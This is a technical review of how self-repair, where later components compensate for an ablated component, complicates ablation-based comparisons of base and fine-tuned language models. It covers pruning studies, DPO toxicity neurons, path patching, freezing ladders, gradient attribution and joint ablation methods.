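Patrawala and colleagues suspect that dropout explains the absence, since both GPT-2 and Phi-3 apply it after their attention and MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues, and later Chhabra and colleagues, suspected that dropout encourages self-repair among heads. Both could be right if training with dropout produces spare heads but makes each layer depend less on the next to correct its output. Two model families are too few to tell, and they differ from the other five in more than dropout. A more direct test would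 be to train otherwise identical models with and without dropout and measure both kinds of compensation in each.

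## Ablation comparisons that did not measure self-repair

Many claims about fine-tuning come from experiments that removed parts of a model and measured how its behaviour changed, but did not measure self-repair. These claims can still be correct. Some would hold however much the model compensated, while others depend on the base and fine-tuned models compensating equally.

### Removing neurons to bring an ability back

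In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial tasks, so they knew what each model had learned before fine-tuning. In their main experiment, a model learned to count how often a letter, usually "a", occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, there was always one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

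When the model had rarely counted "b" in pretraining, it quickly got worse at counting "a" during tuning. Jain and colleagues searched the tuned model for the neurons whose removal would most improve its counting of "a". In models tuned with a small learning rate, pruning (deleting) just 5 to 15 of these neurons restored that ability and reduced accuracy at counting "b". The researchers concluded that tuning had kept the old ability and added a small "wrapper" on top of it.

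Later layers could have compensated for the pruning, but this is less of a problem than when an ablation impairs an ability. Compensation can hide what a component contributes. If pruning brings an ability back, however, the remaining weights must be able to produce it, because pruning adds nothing to the model. Compensation for the lost wrapper would have kept the model counting "b" and hidden the old ability, so restoring that ability is stronger evidence if the model does compensate.

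If an ablation failed to restore an ability, the ability might be gone, or the rest of the model might be maintaining the new behaviour. Self-repair could also distort a comparison of how many neurons a researcher must prune in two tuned models.

The search for neurons is a separate weakness, because choosing neurons whose removal improves performance on a task is a little like training on that task. Running the same search on a model that never learned to count "a" would show how much selection alone can improve performance.

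Jain and colleagues also tested the tuned models without ablation, by training linear probes, which are simple readouts, on the residual stream. In most cases the probes recovered the count of "a" about as well as they did in the pretrained model. This shows that the information was still there, but not that the model could readily use it.

Further training tests more directly whether tuning removed what a model had learned. In a more realistic experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models to write children's stories and then tuned them to avoid plot twists. One tuned model put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the tuned model's share was 56% and the control's was 31%. The tuned model had evidently kept something that helped it relearn. Self-repair does not affect this result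 because the experiment removed no component.

### Ablating a base model to imitate preference tuning

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

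Lee and colleagues trained a probe to find a direction in the residual stream associated with toxicity, and looked for MLP neurons that write along it. DPO barely changed the weights of these "toxic neurons", but the neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO adds a small offset, spread across many earlier neurons, which keeps the residual stream away from states that activate the toxic neurons. The model retains the ability to produce toxic text but bypasses it.

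To check that the toxicity direction mattered, they subtracted it from the base model's residual stream at the last layer, which lowered the toxicity score to 0.245. Almost nothing later in the model can compensate for the change, so self-repair is a minor concern. However, they chose how much to subtract, so the result doesn't measure how much the toxic neurons contribute.

They also multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten in the tuned model, which raised its toxicity to 0.458. Like the pruning result, this shows that an ability survived tuning. Later layers could have counteracted the stronger signal, but they did not stop it from making the text toxic.

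Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) object in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* that amplifying neurons far beyond their original level can't show that DPO works mainly by quieting them. They tested whether it does by quieting the neurons in the base model and comparing the result with DPO's. The last column of the table below is derived from their scores.

| Model or intervention | Toxicity | Share of DPO's reduction |
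|---|---|---|
| Base model, unchanged | 0.453 | – |
| 100 most toxic neurons set to zero | 0.403 | 20% |
| 1,000 most toxic neurons set to zero | 0.436 | 7% |
| 2,000 most toxic neurons with positive activations set to zero | 0.319 | 55% |
| All toxic neurons quieted by DPO, set to their post-DPO levels | 0.335 | 48% |
| Model after DPO | 0.208 | 100% |

Zeroing 1,000 neurons reduced toxicity less than zeroing 100 because many toxic neurons have slightly negative activations. A toxic neuron with a negative activation reduces toxicity, and setting it to zero removes that effect. Yang and colleagues therefore also ran versions that left these neurons unchanged.

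None of these interventions matched DPO, so Yang and colleagues concluded that suppressing toxic neurons does not fully explain its effect. However, self-repair in the base model could weaken the effect of such interventions. Suppose DPO lowers the toxic signal from these neurons by 1.0 and also weakens later units that would otherwise have restored half of that signal. The tuned model then shows the full reduction of 1.0. If researchers lower the same neurons' signal by 1.0 in the base model, the later units still restore half of it, and the net reduction is only 0.5. The researchers might look to other toxic neurons to explain the remaining 0.5, although it comes from the change in compensation.

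This possibility makes the 48% in the table an unreliable estimate of how much of DPO's effect comes through the toxic neurons. It doesn't undermine the finding that quieting those neurons in the base model fails to reproduce DPO's effect, since the experiment tested that directly.

### Signs of compensation in the toxicity results

Yang and colleagues then set several groups of neurons to their average post-DPO levels, and the results hint at compensation. One group was the toxic neurons that DPO had quieted, and another was "anti-toxic" neurons, whose output vectors point away from toxicity. The anti-toxic neurons had negative activations, so they added to toxicity, and DPO made those activations less negative. Adjusting the toxic group alone lowered the toxicity score by 0.118, and adjusting the anti-toxic group alone lowered it by 0.043. Adjusting both lowered it by 0.214, more than the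 sum of the separate reductions, 0.161.

This would be expected if each group partly compensated for changes in the other when its activations were free to change. But the toxicity score need not be linear in the neurons' activations, so even without compensation, two changes together could have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Yang and colleagues based their main estimate of the toxic neurons' role on how much each neuron's output along the toxicity direction changed between the intact base model and the intact tuned model, not on ablation. The quieted toxic neurons contributed about 15.3 of the total reduction of 48.0, or 31.8%. That total includes only neurons that moved away from toxicity. Neurons that moved towards it cancelled most of the reduction, leaving a net change of 7.2. The quieted toxic neurons' contribution is about twice that net change, so their share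 depends heavily on the denominator. Another version of the study, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, gives a share of 4.9%.

Because neither model was ablated, self-repair could not hide the change in a neuron's own output. Self-repair might still help explain why roughly half the neurons wrote more toxicity after tuning, which Yang and colleagues describe as noisy adjustment. Some of these may be later neurons responding to a weaker toxic signal from earlier layers, as later components do when they compensate for an ablation. The calculation cannot distinguish such a response from changes in the neurons' own weights.

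### Heads that emerge in reasoning models

*Thinking Sparks!* tested its "emergent" heads in two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text from a larger model. It set five to ten heads at a time to zero and measured the percentage of problems the models solved on several benchmarks, including the competition mathematics sets AIME 2024 and AMC.

| Heads set to zero | 1.5B model, AIME | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME | 7B model, AMC |
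|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

The paper treats the drops in the smaller model as evidence that the emergent heads matter for reasoning. Self-repair would strengthen this claim, because if the model compensated for the lost heads, they contributed even more than the drops suggest. The drops are still weak evidence, for two reasons. AIME has 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem. Zeroing the trivia heads brought both scores to zero, which shows that removing a few heads can break the small model in ways that may have little to do with reasoning.

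The larger model lost only 3.6 points on AMC when the researchers removed its emergent heads. These heads may contribute less than those in the smaller model, or the larger model may compensate more. Its AIME score rose by 13.3 points, or four problems, which partial self-repair would not explain. *Thinking Sparks!* suggests that some heads are unimportant or confuse the model, but random variation in the sampled answers could also explain some of the rise.

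*Thinking Sparks!* also uses the word "compensatory" for something other than self-repair. When users switch off the explicit reasoning of another model, Qwen3-8B, more heads appear in its circuit, and the paper suggests that they compensate for the missing reasoning. Switching off reasoning leaves every component in place, as in Garg and Beck's experiments with damaged prompts. Setting some of these heads to zero raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6 but lowered the AMC score from 67.4 to 61.4.

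### Circuits found by attribution

Whether a head counts as "emergent" depends on the method used to find each model's circuit. *Thinking Sparks!* uses edge attribution, which estimates the importance of each connection between components without ablating the connections one at a time. The method multiplies the change in the upstream component's output between two prompts by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the result is to that change.

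In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same method to follow Pythia-1.4B as they fine-tuned it on five kinds of arithmetic and algebra problems. At each checkpoint they kept the top-scoring 5% of connections as the circuit. In the three tasks they highlight, the rate of change was two to three times as high for connections as for components. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly by rewiring existing components into a new circuit.

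Changes in compensation could produce some of this apparent rewiring. If a later unit starts to oppose a head more strongly, the connection between them gets a higher score. The method uses the size of each score and ignores its sign, so a connection that suppresses the answer can enter the circuit as easily as one that supports it. The finding that connections changed would still hold, but some of the changes might be in connections that counteract a head. Checking the signs of the scores would help to identify these.

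Part of the gap between connections and components may also come from how they are counted. A component can stay in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so the circuit can gain or lose many connections without gaining or losing any components.

### Following hints before and after alignment

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that change a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example by adding "I think the answer is B". They replaced the outputs of eight attention heads with the same heads' outputs on the question without the hint, and let the later layers change in response. In three instruction-tuned models, this restored the correct answer in 69 to 92% of the cases where the hint had changed it. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8%.

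As with pruning, self-repair is unlikely to explain these successes, because it would have tended to preserve the hint's effect. But the researchers chose the heads by how many answers each one restored alone. A head with good backups would score poorly, so the set may leave out other heads that carry the hint.

To compare base and aligned models, Gupta, Zhang and Jin reset one whole attention layer at a time to its output without the hint. Resetting the most effective layer removed, on average, 51% of the hint-induced errors in base models and 54% in aligned ones. They call this comparison weak because it covers only five models and the estimates are imprecise. Self-repair is another reason for caution, since layers that contribute differently can have similar ablation effects. Prompt format may matter too, because the base models received plain text and the aligned models received chat-formatted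 prompts.

Their main conclusion, that the mechanism already exists before alignment, requires only that resetting attention has a real effect in the base model. That effect is large, since resetting attention removes half of the errors. The conclusion does not depend on the two percentages reflecting equal contributions.

Another of their comparisons is more exposed to self-repair. They fine-tuned a base Llama model on about 200 examples of either general assistant conversations or code, and then reset the same eight heads. This restored 54 to 73% of the changed answers after training on conversations, but 37 to 58% after training on code. The difference might arise because the heads carry less of the hint in the code-trained models, or because other heads make up for them more. Counting restored answers also ignores partial effects, because a reset that moves the model most of the way back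 to the right answer counts the same as one that does nothing.

### When a change in damage shows a change in importance

Showing that a head gained or lost importance requires stronger evidence from ablation than showing that it does something. When the model partly compensates for the loss of a late head, the measured damage is only a lower bound on the head's direct effect. Large damage after fine-tuning therefore shows that the head matters in the tuned model, but small damage in the base model does not show that the head mattered less before tuning.

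With the earlier notation, where T is damage, D is direct effect and r is the repair fraction, the ratio between base model A and tuned model B is

D_B / D_A = (T_B / T_A) × (1 − r_A) / (1 − r_B)

If a researcher knows only that the repair fractions in both models lie between 0.2 and 0.7, ablating a head whose direct effect is unchanged could do up to 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, times as much damage in one model as in the other. Only a larger difference would show that the direct effect had changed.

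Chhabra and colleagues ran their group ablations inside isolated circuits, so self-repair is less likely to have distorted their results. It is even less of a concern for claims that a mechanism survived fine-tuning when those claims rest on what the same heads can do with the rest of the model ablated, as in Prakash and colleagues' work on entity tracking.

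## Blocking compensation by freezing downstream components

Freezing the later parts of a model stops them from compensating for an ablation. When all of them are frozen, the drop in the logit difference is the ablated head's direct effect. Freezing them a few at a time shows which parts compensate.

A researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores the output of every head and MLP, along with the scale of the final normalisation. In a second run on the same prompt, the researcher ablates one head, overwrites every later output with its stored value and reads the logits. Only the head's own contribution has changed, so the logit difference falls by

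D = u · (c − c′) / s

where c is the head's clean output, c′ is its replacement, and u and s are the answer direction and the clean scale, as before. Two checks catch most coding mistakes. Freezing everything without ablating anything should leave the logits unchanged, and the drop after ablation should match the formula.

The formula uses only the clean values and the replacement, so it needs no second run. Direct logit attribution leaves out the replacement and gives u · c / s. If a head adds 2.0 logits and its average output over similar prompts adds 0.4, direct logit attribution gives 2.0, while freezing under mean ablation gives 1.6. The damage should be compared with 1.6, because the ablation removed only that many logits.

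*Successor Heads* (2023) studies heads that turn an item in a series into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday. Its shortcut for blocking compensation is to run every layer normally and then replace the head's output with the ablated one at the end of the model. Later layers can't respond to the ablation, but the final normalisation still can unless the researcher also fixes its scale.

### Freezing and path patching

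Path patching, as Wang and colleagues first used it, freezes the other attention heads but lets the MLPs and normalisation respond.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through a network. Take a model with one head h and one later layer g, and ignore normalisation. The output is x + h(x) + g(x + h(x)), so the input x reaches it by four paths. Path patching gives each path its own copy of the input:

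output = x₀ + h(x₁) + g(x₂ + h(x₃))

Replacing only x₁ with another prompt changes what the head writes directly to the output and gives the same result as freezing g. Replacing only x₃ gives the indirect effect, and replacing both gives the total effect of ablating the head.

Path patching can also keep a chosen indirect route open. For an S-inhibition head, a researcher could let the change reach the name movers while blocking every other route. Direct logit attribution can't do this because it measures only the direct path.

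Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the method to test whether a set of paths explains a behaviour. They give the remaining paths input from a different prompt and measure how much the output changes. They warn that a good result shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient, and that the set may be incomplete. If several identical components determine the output by majority vote, any set containing a majority passes the test perfectly. The same paths could therefore pass in a base model and its tuned version even if the two models have different backup components.

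### A ladder of runs

A researcher can freeze downstream components in steps, from none to all. The table uses invented numbers to show this for the head from the start of the report, which adds 2 logits in both checkpoints.

| Frozen downstream | Damage, base | Damage, tuned | Increase, base | Increase, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Final normalisation | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
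| Normalisation and named backups | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Everything | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each increase is the repair that the newly frozen components had been providing. Normalisation provided 0.2 logits of repair in both models. The named backups provided 0.2 in the base model and 1.0 in the tuned model, and the other frozen components provided 0.1 and 0.2. Total repair grew from 0.5 to 1.4 logits, and the named backups accounted for 0.8 of that 0.9 increase.

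The result depends on which heads the researcher lists as backups. The list should include backup heads found in either checkpoint, because the repair from any omitted head appears in the last row instead.

Some downstream heads compensate for an ablation by adding support for the correct answer, while others normally lower its score and do so less after the ablation. Freezing either kind of head increases the measured damage, so freezing alone can't distinguish them. The stored clean outputs can help, because they show which heads were already lowering the correct answer's score before the ablation.

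### The order of freezing

The size of each step depends on the order in which the researcher freezes the components. Suppose the tuned model has a late head that suppresses whatever name the earlier heads predict. After the ablation, the backups add 1.4 logits. The suppressor subtracts 0.2 logits less because the ablated head no longer contributes, but 0.4 more because the backups contribute more. With the normalisation frozen, the total repair is 1.4 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.2 logits, as in the table.

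Freezing the backups first removes both the 1.4 logits they restore and the 0.4 logits of extra suppression they cause, so their share of the repair is 1.0 and the suppressor's is 0.2. Freezing the suppressor first lowers the damage from 0.8 to 0.6, so its share is −0.2 and the backups' is 1.4.

Neither order is more correct than the other, but both checkpoints need to use the same one. Running the ladder in more than one order shows whether the conclusion depends on the order. For example, if the reverse order attributes 0.3 logits to the base model's backups and none to anything else, the backups account for 1.1 logits of the change in that order and 0.8 in the original order, which is most of the change in both cases.

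The normalisation's share of the repair also varies, because the normalisation rescales whatever the other components have written. Rushing and Nanda froze everything downstream of an ablated head, either including the normalisation or leaving it free, and found that leaving it free recovered a significant part of the lost logits. If the tuned model's intact logit difference is 6.0, the table's figures imply that the normalisation enlarges the surviving terms by about 3.8%. That restores 0.20 logits when the other components can respond, but only 0.15 when they are frozen.

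### Finding masked components with gradients

Running a ladder for every component would take too long in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt gives Chinchilla 70B 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each token position separately. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all these effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. It scores components the same way edge attribution scores connections.

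Self-repair can make a gradient-based estimate of an ablation's effect far too small. The gradient adds up every path from the component to the output, so it includes compensation as well as the direct effect. Suppose ablating a head directly removes 2.0 logits and later layers restore 1.8, leaving damage of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the compensation by 10%, it predicts a repair of 1.98 and damage of 0.02. The estimated damage is then 90% too small, and the head falls far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues call a component missed in this way a false negative.

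Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a correction called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This has the same effect as holding the layer at its clean output, so any compensation through it disappears from the estimate. With L layers, a component's score is

score = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|

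The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer removes its direct effect along with everything else.

Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and all the compensation passes through layer 22. Dropping layer 22 gives an estimate of 2.0, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 layers gives 0.02. The score is (2.0 + 0.44) / 23, or about 0.11. This is about half the true damage but five times the original estimate, which may be enough for a researcher to notice the head and test it properly.

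Kramár and colleagues tried this on Pythia-12B with a prompt asking for the country in which Barcelona lies. They highlighted three neurons that GradDrop moved sharply up the ranking. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, while the median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. If compensation was incomplete, those two ratios correspond to repair fractions of 0.81 and 0.92. The third neuron had no direct effect, so direct logit attribution would have missed it, and any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

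GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They recommend it mainly for single prompt pairs. For attention heads, much of the improvement on the Barcelona prompt came from a separate correction in AtP\*, which recomputes the attention weights instead of relying on their gradient.

The method is also poor at finding the backups themselves. Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores identify the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AtP\* with GradDrop reached 0.665, and plain attribution patching reached 0.650. GradDrop uncovers heads whose importance is hidden by compensation, but a backup has little influence to uncover in the intact model.

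A later method, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), changes the gradient more selectively. It treats the normalisation scale as a constant in the backward pass, which blocks repair through changes in that scale. It also recomputes the attention weights to spread them more evenly, which reduces the cancellation within a head that occurs when lowering attention to one token raises attention to others.

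GradDrop's separate estimates for each layer may be more useful than the final score for comparing checkpoints. In the example, the jump from 0.02 to 2.0 shows that the compensation passes through layer 22. If the jump occurred at another layer after tuning, a researcher would know which layer to examine. Kramár and colleagues did not test this use, and they evaluated how well their scores rank components rather than whether the sizes of the scores are accurate. Researchers would need to check any difference between checkpoints with real ablations.

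### When freezing blocks ordinary work

Freezing later components also stops them from passing on the ablated head's signal. In the earlier example of an S-inhibition head, the direct effect was 0.1 logits, the signal relayed by later heads contributed 1.5, and compensation restored 0.6. Ablation therefore causes a loss of 1.0 logits with nothing frozen and 0.1 with everything frozen. The measured damage falls as the researcher freezes more components, even though freezing also blocks the model's compensation.

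Freezing only the compensating heads avoids this if they are separate from the relays. The damage would then rise from 1.0 to 1.6, which correctly gives a repair of 0.6. But some components may both compensate and relay, and then no choice of what to freeze separates the two effects.

Checking a head's indirect path in the intact model shows how serious the problem is for that head. McDougall and colleagues ablated the direct and indirect paths of head 10.7 separately and found that most of its effect on the model's loss went through the direct path. If the same holds in both checkpoints, a full freeze captures most of what the head does. For a head that works through other heads, the direct effects are still correct, but comparing them gives little evidence of whether the head's role has changed, so the researcher needs to compare the effect along the relevant path.

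Choosing that path takes care, because a head can affect the output through others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how two induction heads in a small model continue repeated text. The paths in the standard explanation accounted for only 28% of the heads' effect on the loss, while a longer list, built over several rounds of testing, accounted for 74%. If fine-tuning shifts a head's effect onto a path that the measurement leaves out, the head will seem to have lost influence.

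### Combinations that never occur in normal use

Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation or using path patching to keep an ablated model closer to its normal state. But freezing also creates unusual states, because some components' outputs reflect the ablation and others' do not.

McDougall and colleagues tested the two negative heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10. They blocked what head 10.7 sends to later components but left its direct output in place. They expected head 11.10 to suppress a word that 10.7 had already suppressed, because 11.10 no longer received 10.7's output. Restoring the connection between the two heads roughly halved the increase in the model's loss, so about half of the apparent indirect effect on loss depended on cutting that connection. The overall change in the model's predictions was nearly the same whether or not the connection was restored.

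A full freeze avoids this problem because the direct effect is only a term in a sum, and no later component computes anything from the mixed state. The middle rows of the ladder are vulnerable because live components there respond to a combination of inputs that no prompt would produce. The problem therefore doesn't affect a comparison of direct effects between checkpoints, but it could account for a small difference in the share credited to the backups.

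A closely matched replacement makes the mixed state less strange. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, but replacing that input with the one from a prompt containing a different number gave 88.0%. The noise seems to have disrupted the head's detection of any number in the text, which they did not want to study.

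### Different output weights

A head's direct effect depends on the unembedding as well as on the head's output. If tuning changes the unembedding, a head can write the same vector and still have a different direct effect. For instance, the same head output might contribute 2.0 logits in the base model and 2.6 in the tuned model.

To check for this, a researcher can apply the tuned model's output weights and normalisation scale to the head's output from the base model. If the result is also 2.6, the head's contribution has not changed. The test makes sense only if both checkpoints represent the same information in the same residual stream directions, which is more likely after light tuning.

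If tuning leaves the unembedding and the final normalisation's weights untrained, the map from the residual stream to the logits can differ between the two models only in the normalisation scale, which is easy to record. If tuning changes these weights, the repair fraction stays the same as long as the new weights scale every logit by the same factor. It can change if they amplify some directions in the stream more than others, since the ablated head and its backups may write in different directions.

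### Compensation in earlier layers

Ahmad and colleagues point out that direct logit attribution becomes less reliable further from the output, and argue that this is why researchers who rely on it have found compensating components only in late layers. A head in the middle of the model might take over a lost step and pass the result to a late head, which writes the answer. A tally of direct effects, like the one McGrath and colleagues used for whole layers, would attribute any resulting increase to the late head, even though the middle head did the repair. If the repair keeps the late head's output unchanged, the tally shows no compensation.

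A researcher can find such a component by freezing only that component at its clean output and letting everything after it respond. The damage then includes whatever the component passed on to later heads, and so do the contributions that Ahmad and colleagues measured.

This limit matters less for heads near the end of the model, because only later components can compensate for them. Their total repair, D − T, also stays correct wherever the compensation happens, since it doesn't depend on which components did the compensating. For a head in an early or middle layer, a comparison based only on late readouts could miss a change in compensation.

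## Measuring compensation by joint and graded ablation

Freezing requires researchers to know which components to freeze, and it raises the measured damage whether those components are backups or counterweights. Joint ablation can find the components and distinguish backups from counterweights. Researchers remove the primary heads, then remove another unit and check whether its loss does more damage than it does in the intact model. In graded ablation, they vary how much of the primary signal remains, so they can apply interventions of equal strength to two checkpoints.

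### How much more a unit matters

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, gives every unit outside the primary set a score. Let S be the primary set, u another unit such as a head, and T the damage from an ablation. In terms of the logit difference, the growth in u's effect is

growth = [T(S and u) − T(S)] − T(u)

The bracketed term is the damage from losing u when S is already ablated, and T(u) is the damage from losing u in the intact model. A unit that matters equally in both cases has zero growth, however important it is.

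The published score measures effects on the whole output instead of the logit difference. For each ablation, Gong and colleagues record how much every token's logit changes, then take the variance of these changes, weighting each token by the probability the intact model gave it. The score is the variance from ablating u after S is removed, minus the variance from ablating u in the intact model. It can be computed without specifying a correct answer, but variance doesn't keep the direction of the changes, so the score doesn't show whether a unit helps or hurts the answer.

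A two-unit example shows why the primary set has to be removed. Suppose a primary head contributes 2 logits to a logit difference of 3. Unit b supplies those 2 logits if the head fails, and unit n never affects the answer:

logit difference = 1 + 2 × [q + (1 − q) × b]

Here q is 1 while the head works and 0 after its ablation, and b is 1 or 0 in the same way.

| Ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
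| Nothing | 3 |
| b alone | 3 |
| n alone | 3 |
| Head alone | 3 |
| Head and b | 1 |
| Head and n | 3 |

The growth is 2 for b and 0 for n, even though ablating either one in the intact model changes nothing. This is a numerical version of the case Gong and colleagues construct in the proof described earlier.

Their second proof shows that the growth in u's effect equals the sum of all interactions between u and the members of S, including those that involve three or more units. Units interact when ablating them together does more or less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

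Suppose a backup contributes nothing while either of two primary heads works, and adds 1 logit once both are removed. Removing the backup with either primary head alone shows no growth in the backup's effect. Removing it with both shows a growth of 1, which comes entirely from the three-way interaction, so a search over pairs would miss this backup. The sum of the interactions can also mislead, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel, and it doesn't show which primary head a backup responds to.

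### Finding the backups in GPT-2 small

The indirect-object circuit has a documented set of backups to test against. Gong and colleagues measured the damage from removing the name movers alone, the backups alone, and both together.

| Heads removed | Sum of single-head damages | Damage when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

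The intact logit difference was 2.57. Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as predicted from the single-head effects. The backups together contributed 0.30 logits in the intact model and 1.02 after the name movers were removed, an increase of 0.72.

Gong and colleagues then ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by their score and measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. The AUC was 0.941, against 0.665 for the gradient method AtP\*, the best of the standard attribution methods they ran on the intact model. Ranking heads by their effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting their intact effect, gave 0.758. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the subtraction, which discounts heads that already mattered in the intact model. Counting only pairwise interactions gave 0.927, so interactions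 among three or more heads added little. Another ranking from the intact model, based on how closely the size of each head's output varies with that of the name movers, reached 0.93, but removing the heads it chose reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups less well.

The ranking is less precise than a reader might infer from 0.941. Only four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight, and about six ranked in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20, but the overall difference between the two rankings was not statistically significant.

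The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, overall change to the output and depth. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A strong disturbance alone therefore doesn't reveal these backups. Rescaling by the normalisation layers doesn't explain the result either, since holding their scales fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.

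### Does growth measure repair?

Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads produce the repair by removing the name movers and freezing eight other heads at their clean outputs. Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely.

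A large loss doesn't prove that the frozen heads are backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by AtP\* caused a loss of 1.36 logits, though none of them was a documented backup. Freezing heads chosen by their change in direct contribution caused a loss of 1.62 logits, but that selection repeatedly included the copy suppressor, head 10.7, which is a counterweight rather than a backup.

The score also correlates only weakly with how much each head contributes to repair. Gong and colleagues compared the two in 12 tests, using four primary sets and three prompt templates for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged 0.12. Conditional co-ablation seems better suited to finding candidates than to measuring their compensation, which still requires freezing or a signed measure of damage.

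Gong and colleagues also tested eight models outside GPT-2, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. These models have no documented backups, so the test was indirect. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by the score, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated sequences of random tokens. The drop was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when the ten heads were chosen at random.

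This is weaker evidence of compensation, because removing heads that were important all along would also cause a large drop. Ablating ten heads chosen by their ordinary single-ablation effects caused a larger drop in three of the eight models. Rushing and Nanda had also noticed informally that induction heads don't seem to get repaired, so this behaviour may be a poor test. Two of the eight models were instruction-tuned, but the test did not include their base versions.

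### Joint ablation in two checkpoints

To compare two checkpoints, researchers can run the same joint ablations in both and keep the sign of each effect. The table below shows two versions of the earlier example, in which the head adds 2 logits in both checkpoints but compensation rises from 0.5 to 1.4. In the first version, the compensating unit is a backup that is inactive until the head is ablated. In the second, it is a unit that normally opposes the head and stops doing so when the head is ablated.

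| | Backup, base | Backup, tuned | Counterweight, base | Counterweight, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, head alone | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Damage, other unit alone | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Damage, both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Growth | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Ablating the head alone does the same damage in both versions, and the growth is also the same. The versions differ in the other two rows. Removing a dormant backup from the intact model has no effect, whereas removing a counterweight improves the answer. Removing the head and its backup together does 2 logits of damage in both checkpoints, which is the head's full contribution. Removing the head and its counterweight does less damage in the tuned model because the pair contributes less to ordinary answers there.

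The published score would not detect the counterweight. The unit's squared effect falls from 0.25 to 0 in the base model and from 1.96 to 0 in the tuned one, so its score is negative even though it compensates in both. Gong and colleagues designed the score to find units that gain importance, but a counterweight loses importance when there is nothing left for it to offset.

### A shared measure of the output

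The published score also weights tokens by the model's own clean probabilities, which fine-tuning changes. Suppose only two tokens have any real probability, and the correct one has probability p. A change of d logits between them has a variance of p(1 − p)d². If a backup's effect grows from 0 to 1 logit, the score is 0.24 in a base model with p = 0.60 and about 0.05 in a tuned model with p = 0.95. The backup changes the logits by the same amount in both models, but its score is about five times lower in the tuned model because p is higher.

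Using one set of probabilities for both checkpoints, such as the base model's on each prompt, removes this difference. The choice still determines which tokens count most, so repeating the calculation with the tuned model's probabilities is worthwhile. Sharing probabilities doesn't correct for the size of the logits. If fine-tuning doubled every logit, the score would quadruple because it squares the changes. Dividing each logit change by the checkpoint's clean logit difference before squaring would correct for this simple case. For tasks with a known right answer, the signed logit difference is easier to interpret than either version of the score.

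### Interaction terms in ordinary patching

Interactions also affect ablations of a single head. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two ways of testing a head with a clean prompt and an altered one. In the usual ablation, the model runs on the clean prompt and only the head receives its output from the altered one. In the reverse test, the model runs on the altered prompt and only the head gets its clean output back. If effects simply added up, the two tests would agree. In general,

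ablation effect = restoration effect + interaction

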